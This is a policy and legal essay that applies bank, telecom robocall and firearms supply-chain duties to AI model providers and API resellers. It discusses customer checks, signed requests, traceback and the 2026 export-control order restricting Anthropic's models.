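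Egan and Heim expect some customers to evade the threshold by splitting their purchases, as money launderers split cash deposits. If the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a developer buys 3 × 10²⁴ from each of four cloud companies, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, but each company sees only 30 per cent of the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest a first warning at 50 per cent, so none of the four would issue one. They argue that training is hard to split because it works best on thousands of chips wired closely together. Cloud companies could also compare customer lists with a cryptographic method that discloses only the names they have in common, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

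The scheme does not cover running finished models, which is how the letter-writer and the Tennessee perpetrator caused harm. A threshold based on computing power would never catch a man generating three hundred short letters. The paper's argument that a company can cut off remote access at any time, whereas a country cannot take back a chip it has exported, applies better to model providers. The paper also warns against a duty without penalties. Regulators barely enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

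### The shutdown of June 2026

Commerce eventually used a different power, export control, against an AI company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, it ordered the company to suspend all access to its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to a law firm's alert on LexBlog.

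Providers collect little information that indicates a user's nationality. A network address suggests where a user is, but it would misclassify both an American on holiday in Paris and a French student in Ohio. When people use a model through a wrapper, the provider doesn't even have their network addresses. Even a fairly good check would not have been enough. If a million people used the two models, 300,000 of them foreign, and a check caught 99 per cent of those, 3,000 would still have had access in breach of the order. A bank with the same error rate might well satisfy its regulator, but Anthropic's order, as the company described it, allowed no margin for error.

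The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a narrow gap in the safeguards, which exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about.

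Commerce relaxed the order two weeks later, on 26 June, letting a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic could apply this exemption without checking passports because it depended on a user's employer. Commerce then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Atlantic Council, 2026, *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*). The administration has since drawn up a broader framework for AI models but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

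### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, according to an article on the legal site Just Security. Export rules cover technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

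It is unclear whether Anthropic releases technology when its models answer questions. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are the clearest example of technology, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them alone would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could also count, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory might justify restricting dangerous answers, but the letter restricted two entire models.

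Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to a model alone is probably not a release. Commerce said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export.

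The essay has the better reading of the current rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, to support a ban on every foreign national. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access as it controls exports. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Anthropic restored access eight days later, so a court has less reason to decide the question.

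If access counts as an export, a reseller that runs a gateway in Singapore and serves a customer in Indonesia may be exporting too, and the provider would need to know far more about end users. The government can impose civil penalties for unlicensed exports without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, so a provider could owe a penalty because of an end user it had no way to identify.

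### The bills and proposals of 2026

Congress has concentrated on Chinese companies that copy American models. A leading example is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a House bill that Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts through which people in China, Russia or other designated countries can use American models that are closed to them. Many relays would fit that definition.

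The bill would require the State Department to identify, within 180 days of enactment, those who copy American models without permission and the account networks that supply them. Commerce would publish advice on detection and set up a confidential channel for providers to share information voluntarily. The State Department would publish a list of the copiers. Export officials would vote on whether to add the copiers and the networks that helped them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

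The bill would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to check any customers, and whether it covers a relay depends on where the relay's customers are. It would cover a relay in Singapore that supplied Chinese companies, but not one that sold only to forgers in Ohio. The president apparently could not freeze the Singapore relay's property, however, unless the relay had ties to a designated country or was copying models itself. The House Select Committee also supports the STOP Shells Act, which would extend export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by a blacklisted company. Neither bill would give victims a claim for damages.

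Feldman and co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers. Another article on Just Security recommends using such tools, including the Entity List and a new sanctions order, in stages against Chinese companies that copy models. These measures would probably achieve more against wholesalers than against small relays. The House Select Committee describes one wholesaler, Chatfire, that supplies credentials to more than 70 smaller relays and handles over $1 million of API use a day. A business of that size has more to lose than someone reselling through a chat group, and shutting it down would interrupt dozens of smaller relays, at least until they found another supplier.

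The Atlantic Council recommends "Know Your Vendor" rules and mandatory disclosure of owners along the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. It would also track individuals who move from a restricted company to a new one. It notes that OpenAI and Google have sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely military ties. The sales were legal because current export law does not restrict these subsidiaries' use of AI. The Council compares these sales to the spyware trade, in which companies such as Israel's QuaDream set up foreign subsidiaries to escape export controls.

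If the letter-app company bought through Vercel and a cloud marketplace, Anthropic could use these rules to learn who owned each firm in between, but not who the forger was. The rules would also help buyers, because an app company that had to ask its supplier where the access came from might discover that it was dealing with a relay. The proposal does not specify who would receive the disclosures, how small a reseller would have to be to be exempt, or what would happen to a supplier that accepted a false disclosure. The 2024 cloud proposal specified more of these details.

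### Bank duties in an AI chain

No current bill contains a full set of customer checks for model providers. Banks' existing duties suggest what such a law might include.

| Bank duty | Counterpart for a model provider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verify whoever opens an account | Verify each API customer | Borrowed papers and stolen keys |
| Identify the customer's owners | Ask who owns or controls each app company and gateway | Owners can lie, and public registers often cannot expose them |
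| Predict normal activity and look for departures | Record what an app does, which models it needs and how much it expects to use | A relay can spread its traffic over many accounts |
| Ask a foreign bank about its customers when activity looks wrong | Ask a gateway about the customer behind suspicious requests | The gateway may have no records |
| Refuse shell banks | Refuse resellers with no registered business or named contact | A relay can pose as an ordinary customer |
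| Report suspicions to FinCEN | Report serious misuse to a public agency | Most kinds of AI misuse have no equivalent of FinCEN |
| Keep identity records for five years | Keep customer records and perhaps flagged requests | Zero-retention contracts and the risk of leaks |

Comparing an account's actual activity with its expected activity carries over best. The letter-app company would tell OpenAI to expect letters, mostly in English and mostly during the day. If its account started producing computer code, Chinese homework and medical advice at all hours, OpenAI would have good reason to ask whether the company was reselling access or had lost control of its key. OpenAI would not need to judge whether any single request was criminal.

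Splitting traffic among accounts weakens this check. Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which one busy person could plausibly generate. To detect the splitting, a provider has to compare accounts for shared payment cards, sign-up times or network addresses. Splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank's reports is itself a crime, but prosecutors would have to use general fraud or hacking laws against someone who split API traffic. Congress could create a specific offence without requiring identity checks on honest customers.

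### Reading a prompt and reading a payment

A fair objection to bank-style reporting is that a payment is easier to judge than a request for text. A bank knows the amount, the sender and the recipient, and the law can set a figure, such as $10,000, that triggers a report. Requests for text have no equivalent figure. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is also hard to judge. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that many developers do it with permission and that OpenAI sells tools for it.

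Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of forged bank letters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest requests. In a month when the letter app sends 60,000 requests, 300 of them forgeries, the filter flags 270 forgeries and 597 honest requests, so about 31 per cent of the flags are correct. If only three of the requests were forgeries, the filter would flag about 600 honest requests and at most three forgeries. A duty to report each flag would then send investigators hundreds of honest business letters.

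With safety identifiers, the 270 correct flags would all carry the same code, while the 597 mistaken flags would be spread across hundreds of users. The objection is therefore much stronger against reporting individual requests than against reporting patterns, and detecting patterns does not require proof of identity.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, violent partners and their immigration status. If a provider had to attach a verified name to every conversation, a leak or a subpoena could expose far more than a bank statement does, and some people would stop asking. American law also protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court let Texas make pornography sites verify their visitors' ages, but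 that decision rested on the state's power to keep sexual material from children, which would not justify making adults identify themselves to get help from a chatbot with a letter.

Checking businesses raises fewer of these problems than checking their users. Under a rule modelled on the 2024 proposal, the letter-app company would have to give its name and its owners' names, but its customers could stay anonymous to OpenAI. Such a rule might therefore not help the retired teacher find the man who cheated her. For dangerous uses, a legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the app company to keep a login or payment record and disclose it only under a court order. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act contains a similar limit. Under the act, a service does not count as a fraudulent account network solely because it masks users' locations so that people in China can speak freely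 online.

### Small developers and spending limits

Checks cost proportionally more for a small company than for a large one, as small banks have found. A student who buys $5 of API credit to try an idea is not worth a $30 identity check, and a provider might refuse such customers. Exempting accounts that spend little would help, but relays could exploit the exemption. Chatfire's business, at $1 million a day, comes to about $30 million a month. If the exemption covered accounts spending up to $1,000 a month, Chatfire could stay under the limit with 30,000 accounts, not many more than in the network that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The forger would also be exempt, because three hundred letters might cost him a few dollars.

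A better exemption would depend on what the account can do. A new customer could use a model to write letters after a light check, but would have to identify its business before using one to edit photographs of real people or search for software flaws. Small gateways could share the cost by adopting their supplier's programme for checking customers, as the 2024 proposal allowed American resellers to do. A forger could still use the model to write letters, so providers would have to rely on patterns of use to catch him.

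### Models that need no account

Customer checks at the API don't cover open-weight models. A forger whom OpenAI rejects could use one for free, and forging bank letters does not require an especially capable model. Egan and Heim also warn that American rules could drive customers to cloud companies in countries with looser rules.

These alternatives weaken the case for checking customers who want ordinary writing more than the case for checking those who want rare abilities. The strongest hosted models matter most to someone trying to break into a company's network, and a provider that checks such customers withholds a model they can't easily download. Some people who use open-weight models rent servers to run them, and the 2024 cloud proposal would have covered the foreign customers among them. But nobody would check a man who runs a nudify model on his own computer. Customer checks cannot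 help his victims, who would need another remedy, such as a claim against the model's maker or the site that hosts the pictures.

### Providers that police their rivals

A gateway that sells access to several providers' models competes with each provider's sales staff. If it had to tell OpenAI who its customers were, OpenAI could approach them directly. OpenAI's approval rule already lets it decide which gateways may sell its models, and a legal duty to check gateways would give it a defensible reason to refuse a rival. Antitrust law offers limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that a dominant company generally has no duty to help its competitors.

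Commerce's 2024 proposal reduces the first danger because the reseller would normally keep its customers' names and send the supplier a description of its programme and an annual report. An independent auditor could inspect the records. Reducing the second danger requires written criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone other than the provider. Providers that shared lists of banned users would need to offer the same protections, since a person banned by mistake at one company could otherwise lose access to all of them.

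## Common-carrier rules and what robocalls changed

A dominant model provider can usually refuse to sell to a rival gateway, but an American telephone company has much less freedom to turn customers away. It is a common carrier, which means it must serve everyone on equal terms and in return is mostly not liable for what it carries. Some scholars want similar rules for AI models. But Congress and regulators have had to rewrite these rules for phone companies since 2017, because small and often anonymous resellers were carrying enormous numbers of fraudulent calls.

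### The duty to serve and the protection that goes with it

The duty comes from the Communications Act of 1934. Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request and at reasonable rates, and Section 202 forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers. A phone company may give a call centre a bulk discount, but it can't refuse to serve a trade union because the company's managers dislike unions. In 1976 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, applied these sections to resale and held that carriers generally could not stop customers from buying capacity in bulk and reselling it.

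Courts thought it unfair to hold a company liable for messages it had to carry. Under section 612 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a public utility with a duty to transmit messages is not liable for transmitting one it knows to be false and defamatory. It loses this protection only if the sender had no legal excuse for the message and the employee who transmitted it knew or had reason to know this. In *O'Brien v. Western Union* (1940), a federal appeals court applied much the same rule to telegrams.

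Telephone companies have even more protection. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a subscriber used leased equipment to play recorded attacks on a church leader to anyone who called. The church leader complained, but the company left the equipment in place. New York's highest court held that the company had not published the recordings, and a concurring judge distinguished telegraph companies, whose employees take part in sending each message. OpenAI does more than a telegraph company's employees because its computers also compose the message.

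The FCC has a separate test under which, since 1992, a carrier has been responsible for other people's illegal calls only if it was highly involved in them, or had actual notice of the illegal use and failed to take steps to stop it. In 2015 the FCC said that whether a calling platform counts as the maker of a call its customer ordered depends partly on whether the platform knowingly let customers break the law and whether it helped them disguise their numbers. In 2017 it fined the platform Dialing Services $2.88 million. The company had kept placing robocalls to mobile phones after an official warning. The FCC's test for carriers is harsher than the Supreme Court's copyright rule in *Cox v. Sony*, under which ignoring a warning is not enough for liability.

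### What cheap resale did to the phone network

A test based on notice works when there are few carriers and each has a reputation to protect, but internet calling changed those conditions. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), a wholesale call to an American mobile phone now costs less than a penny a minute from almost anywhere. Some carriers bill in six-second steps, so a call the victim ends at once costs almost nothing. Small internet phone companies with rented servers, online sign-up and few staff specialise in this traffic, and new ones are easy to start.

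A fraudulent call may pass through several of these companies before it reaches a large carrier. Each knows only the company that passed it the call, much as Anthropic would know only Vercel if the letter app bought access through it. To trace a call, investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company in the chain.

As late as 2007, FCC staff reminded large carriers that they generally could not block calls. In 2017 the FCC began to let them block calls that were almost certainly illegal, such as those from unassigned numbers. It now requires them to block calls in some cases.

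### Signing calls

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, made phone companies vouch for the numbers that appear on their customers' calls. Its main tool is STIR/SHAKEN, a signing system that most companies had to install on their internet-based networks by June 2021. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a digitally signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller and their right to use that number. The recipient's phone company checks the record and can use it to block the call or label it as suspicious.

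Suppose the man with the forged bank letter also phones the retired teacher. The grade his call gets depends on what his phone company knows about him and his number.

- **A:** The company knows its customer and has verified his link to the number on the screen.
- **B:** It knows its customer but has not verified that link, for example because he is displaying the bank's number.
- **C:** It has no relationship with the caller, as when an American company receives the call from a foreign one.

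A fraudulent call can correctly receive an A if the forger calls from a number his phone company assigned to him. The grade then helps investigators find him but does not warn the teacher.

### Registration, refusal and traceback

The FCC also wanted to know who the phone companies were, so in 2021 it opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register in which each company describes its business and its measures against illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts more than 11,000 filings and confirms that resellers must file too. A phone company may accept calls directly only from companies in the register. If the FCC removes a company, the others must stop accepting calls directly from it within two business days.

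The phone company where a call starts must also know its customers and take effective measures to stop them from making illegal calls. Every phone company must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies that pass it calls are not using it to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic". The FCC calls this knowing one's upstream provider. This duty resembles an American bank's duty towards a foreign bank, but it covers domestic companies as well.

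When an illegal call gets through, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies that the FCC has designated for the task, can trace it. A trace begins with a credible report from a carrier, the police, a call-blocking app or a business that fraudsters are impersonating. The group notifies the recipient's phone company, which looks up who handed it the call and enters the name in a secure online system. Each named company does the same until the trace reaches the caller's own phone company or a company fails to respond. Since January 2024 each company has had 24 hours to respond. At the 2024 average of 4.9 hops, a trace should take about five days if every company meets the deadline.

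If the FCC's staff identify a company as a source of illegal calls, they can order it to investigate and report back. If it fails to respond properly or keeps sending similar calls, they can issue a final order that requires the companies next in the chain to refuse all its calls, starting 30 days later. The sanction works even if the company has no money and its owner is abroad.

### The fake Biden calls

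On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters in the state. An imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number that belonged to the household of a former state party chair, who was campaigning for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls.

The FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), the notice in which it proposed a penalty, sets out the chain.

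| Who | Part in the calls | What they knew about the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer, a political consultant | Ordered the recording and the calls | He was responsible for the calls |
| Voice Broadcasting | Ran the campaign for Kramer | Kramer was its client |
| Life Corporation, under the same ownership | Supplied the equipment and passed the calls to Lingo | Voice Broadcasting was using its equipment |
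| Lingo Telecom | Put 3,978 of the calls on the public network and graded them all A | Life had been its customer for 16 years |
| The voter's phone company | Delivered the call | The displayed number, plus Lingo's name and grade if the signature reached it |

Lingo's policy was to grade a customer's calls A, even when they displayed numbers Lingo had not assigned to that customer, if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and check their right to the numbers. Life had signed a one-page form to this effect in July 2021. Lingo also relied on its earlier research into Life and on Life's calling history, but did nothing to check this number. The FCC objected that Lingo had passed the whole responsibility to its customer. OpenAI's contract with the letter-app company similarly passes responsibility to the customer, although OpenAI doesn't certify anything to the public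 based on that contract.

By 31 January, only ten days after the calls, the Industry Traceback Group had told the FCC that Lingo had originated them and that Life was Lingo's customer. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop such traffic and told other phone companies that they could block all Lingo's calls if Lingo did not act within 48 hours.

In May the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Lingo settled in August for $1 million, payable in four instalments. Under the settlement, also published as *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo may grade a call A only if it assigned the number itself. It must collect identity documents from businesses that buy the kind of connection Life used. Before carrying another phone company's calls, it must confirm that the company has answered its traceback requests on time for the past year. It may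 not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash for carrying calls.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 and referred the debt to the Justice Department in December, when he still had not paid. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Lingo was the easier target because it had a business to lose. A model provider would be the easier target for the same reason when a relay operator disappears.

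Lingo's penalty went to the Treasury. Federal law lets people who receive an illegal robocall sue the caller for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, but the signing rules give them no similar claim against a carrier that assigns the wrong grade. The League of Women Voters and several voters sued Kramer and the companies in federal court.

The maker of the voice model was outside these rules. Kramer had paid someone $150 to make the recording, and the security firm Pindrop concluded that the voice probably came from the AI company ElevenLabs. The FCC regulates callers and phone companies, so it had no call-signing, registration or traceback duty to enforce against ElevenLabs. Its February 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the robocall law also applies to callers.

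### Did the new rules reduce robocalls?

The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, the year Congress passed the TRACED Act, and about 46 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. From 2021 to 2025 the total stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion a year, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, as Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports 48.7 billion for the 12 months to July 2026, though the monthly figure had risen 15 per cent since October.

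These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49 per cent of the July calls. Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID did fall, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024. But many victims never complain, and nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the new rules. The evidence fits a modest fall in number-faking better than a large fall in unwanted calls.

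Tracebacks reached more companies each year, and new ones kept appearing. A letter from the Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2023, and 1,408 of live scam calls, more than twice the 2023 number. In 69 per cent of the completed robocall tracebacks, the phone company had warned the caller or cut it off. The number of companies that ignored three or more requests fell from 94 to 77. But 275 companies appeared in tracebacks for the first time in 2024, and TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports 30 or more new ones a month in 2025. Some were impostors using the names of genuine phone companies.

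Call signing has similar gaps. Of the 9,242 phone companies registered in September 2025, only 4,084, or 44 per cent, had fully installed it, according to a consumer group's report covered by The Independent. Bad companies can also sign their own calls. In one analysis that an industry firm submitted to the FCC, ten companies identified as the most prolific sources of robocalls had given 89.4 per cent of their calls an A grade.

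### Removals and reforms since 2025

For several years the FCC rarely removed anyone from the register. In December 2024 it told 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. It removed 185 on 6 August 2025 (Telecommunications Law Professionals, *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD*, 2025) and more than 1,200 on 25 August. Most of these removals were for paperwork failures, so their number does not show how many fraudsters lost access. The FCC (2026) announced 14 more removals on 2 September 2026.

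The FCC concedes that its flexible duty to know upstream companies has not worked well enough, because companies that earn money from traffic have little reason to ask questions. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal it issued in May, it would require every phone company to:

- collect information about each upstream company, including its owners, its real place of business and whether another carrier has refused to serve it
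- verify that information and review the company's compliance with robocall rules
- monitor the company's traffic
- refuse or end service if the company is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls

The proposal would also drop "a high volume" from the current rule, so that companies would have to take effective measures against all illegal calls. The FCC cites one analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls examined. It also points out that the United States has about 471 million retail phone connections but only 10,872 registered phone companies, so it is more practical to check companies strictly than to check every customer strictly. By the same reasoning, checking gateways would be more practical than checking every person who uses a model.

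A separate April proposal would set out what phone companies must learn about their customers. In July the FCC proposed further measures to keep dishonest companies out of the register. It then suggested a public scorecard of how well companies deal with illegal calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

In November 2026 the FCC adopted rules under which internet phone companies need new national-security certifications before they can get numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted that month to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers.

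### Should AI models be common carriers?

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the best-known argument for utility-style rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that a few companies dominate the chips, cloud computing and large models that AI applications depend on, and that these markets tend towards monopoly or oligopoly because entry is expensive. A company that controls one layer can favour its own products in the next. If OpenAI launched a letter-writing app, for example, it could charge the independent app more for the same model or cut it off.

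Their remedies come from the law of railways, electricity and telephones, and include duties to serve customers without discrimination, limits on owning businesses at several layers, and publicly run alternatives. These remedies address economic power, and a legislature could adopt them without also adopting the carrier's protection from liability. Someone concerned with free expression might add that refusals by a few companies can affect what millions of people are able to write. Justice Clarence Thomas raised a similar concern about social media in 2021, when he suggested that some platforms resemble common carriers.

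The first argument against treating model providers as common carriers is that models generate text instead of transmitting it. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. A forger types a sentence or two, and OpenAI returns a page that he did not write, so Congress would have to pass a new law to bring models within the rules. Eugene Volokh has defended common-carrier treatment for platforms when they merely host users' posts, but he does not extend the argument to their recommendations. A model's answers are even further from neutral carriage than recommendations are.

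Providers also design their models to refuse some requests. A duty to serve would not force them to help criminals, since carriers may refuse unlawful uses. But many refused requests are lawful and risky, such as questions about dangerous pathogens, and a provider might have to justify each rule for refusing them to a regulator. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority owners in certain countries would be open to challenge as unreasonable discrimination unless the law made an exception.

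The First Amendment is a further obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choice of which posts to show under its own standards is protected expression. A provider could argue that training a model to refuse some requests is a similar choice, but the argument may not succeed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ when a company leaves such decisions to AI, and in the Garcia case Judge Conway declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

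If legislators applied the FCC's 1976 resale rule to AI, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer enforce a blanket ban on reselling access. Many relays would become lawful resellers, and the providers would lose their simplest ground for closing those accounts. Phone regulators opened the network to resellers decades before they required them to register. A legislature that wanted open access to models would do better to require resellers to register as soon as it required providers to allow resale.

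The economic argument is a good reason to stop a dominant provider from favouring its own apps, but a poor reason to protect it from liability. Phone companies got that protection because they carried everyone's messages unchanged, whereas a model provider neither serves everyone nor passes messages on unchanged.

### Signing, tracing and refusing AI requests

The newer robocall duties on phone companies transfer better to AI model providers than the original common-carrier rules do, because they require each company to vouch for the one before it without having to know everyone in the chain.

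A signed request could replace the optional safety identifier. Each reseller would attach its name and a grade showing whether it had verified its customer, merely held an account for it, or was passing on a request from another reseller. If the letter app bought Claude through Vercel and a cloud marketplace, Anthropic would learn which app had sent the request without learning the forger's name. If the app company kept its signing key separate from its API key, a thief who stole only the API key could not sign requests, though one who took over the whole server could. Phone companies reported hacked customer accounts or systems in about 7 per cent of the tracebacks completed in 2024.

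The Lingo case shows the weakness of this idea. A reseller profits from the traffic it vouches for, so its grades are reliable only if it risks a penalty for false ones. A provider would also have to decide what to do with unsigned requests. If it answered them all as before, relays would have no reason to sign.

Traceback is harder for AI-written text than for phone calls. Every company that handles a call, including the victim's own carrier, has a record of it. The teacher has only a letter, which does not show which model wrote it. A traceback body could send a distinctive passage to all the main providers and ask them to search their logs. If Anthropic found the passage, it would name the cloud company, which would name Vercel, which would name the app company, which would look up the user. If each of the other three companies took 24 hours, the search would take about three days after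 Anthropic's reply.

The search would fail if the forger had rewritten the letter, used an open-weight model or bought from a relay that had secretly substituted one. It would also fail if a zero-retention contract had left the provider with no text to search. A provider could instead keep coded fingerprints of short passages, which would still match if the forger had changed only a few sentences. An investigator could still learn from the fingerprints that a law firm's account had produced a particular document, so the body should require a credible complaint before searching, as the Industry Traceback Group does.

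The duty to refuse unregistered companies would turn OpenAI's approval rule into a rule for the whole industry. Any reseller could register, but no provider could sell to one that a regulator had removed, so a gateway removed for ignoring fraud could not switch from GPT to Claude. The decision to exclude a reseller would also move from a competitor to a public body that had to give notice and reasons, which would reduce the danger of providers using safety checks to exclude rival gateways.

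A relay that poses as an ordinary customer would not appear in the register. The phone rules have the same gap, since Life was an ordinary customer of Lingo's while its equipment carried calls for someone else. Providers would still need to look for accounts that behave like resellers, but the register would make it easier to act on them, because a provider could ask any such account to register or lose access without proving that it had served a criminal.

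## Duties on makers of guns and opioids for sales further down the chain

The gun and opioid trades already have the kind of register that AI resellers lack. Every American company that makes or deals in guns needs a federal licence, and every company, pharmacy and doctor that handles opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In both trades, manufacturers sell mainly to wholesalers, who supply shops or pharmacies that the manufacturer may never deal with. Congress has shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over what happens further down the chain, but opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, partly over allegations that they ignored warning signs there.

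### Hamilton v. Beretta

A friend shot Stephen Fox and left him permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun, which the friend had apparently bought from the boot of a car. Fox and relatives of people killed by handguns sued the manufacturers, claiming that the companies had oversupplied states with weak gun laws, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in New York. A jury found that 15 of 25 manufacturers had distributed their guns carelessly, and set damages of $4 million for Fox and his mother. Since nobody knew who had made the gun, each of the three companies that the jury blamed for his injuries owed only a percentage of the damages equal to its share of the national handgun market, about $522,000 in total for the three.

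In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals rejected the formula and held that the manufacturers owed strangers no general duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns, even if crime was foreseeable. The court compared the case with one about a housing project whose owner had left the door locks broken. The owner owed a duty of care to tenants, but not to a passer-by whom an attacker dragged inside from the street. The retired teacher who received the forged bank letter is in the passer-by's position, because she never used OpenAI's service.

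The court also objected that the proposed remedies, such as refusing to supply dealers who sell at gun shows, would cut off many honest dealers. The plaintiffs had no evidence that particular classes of dealer supplied a disproportionate share of crime guns.

The plaintiffs' experts suggested that manufacturers could identify the corrupt dealers from police inquiries. When police recover a gun, the federal firearms bureau (ATF) may ask its manufacturer which distributor bought it, then ask the distributor which dealer did, and so on to the first retail buyer. The manufacturer learns only that ATF asked about the gun, not why it asked or what it found. Even the plaintiffs' law-enforcement experts agreed that manufacturers should not investigate trafficking themselves, because they could endanger undercover officers.

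The court left room for a different result, writing that if a core of corrupt dealers emerged, this "might alter the duty equation". In ATF's figures for 1998, 1.2 per cent of dealers (1,020 of about 83,200) accounted for over 57 per cent of the crime guns traced to current dealers. Those dealers might have been corrupt, or they might simply have sold a lot of guns or suffered thefts. The court also suggested that a manufacturer could be liable for negligent entrustment if it knew, or had reason to know, that a distributor was consistently selling large numbers of guns to traffickers. Congress has since made such evidence harder to obtain by restricting the release of trace data and its use in civil suits.

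The ruling on market share matters to anyone who cannot show which model harmed them. New York had allowed market-share liability for DES, a pregnancy drug that many companies sold in identical form, but guns differ and their manufacturers sell them in different ways. AI models also differ, as do their makers' rules for resellers, so the teacher probably could not sue OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each for a percentage of her damages if she did not know whose model wrote the letter.

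### The federal shield

Chicago, New Orleans and other cities also sued the gun industry to recover what gun crime cost their police and hospitals. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over a third party's criminal use of a gun. Opponents of the law thought the threat from lawsuits was exaggerated and pointed out that only 57 of 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025).

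The Act has several exceptions. Victims can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, for example. They can also sue a manufacturer over a defective gun, but generally not if someone fired it deliberately in a crime. The most important exception for supply chains applies when a company knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the victim must first show the underlying, or predicate, violation.

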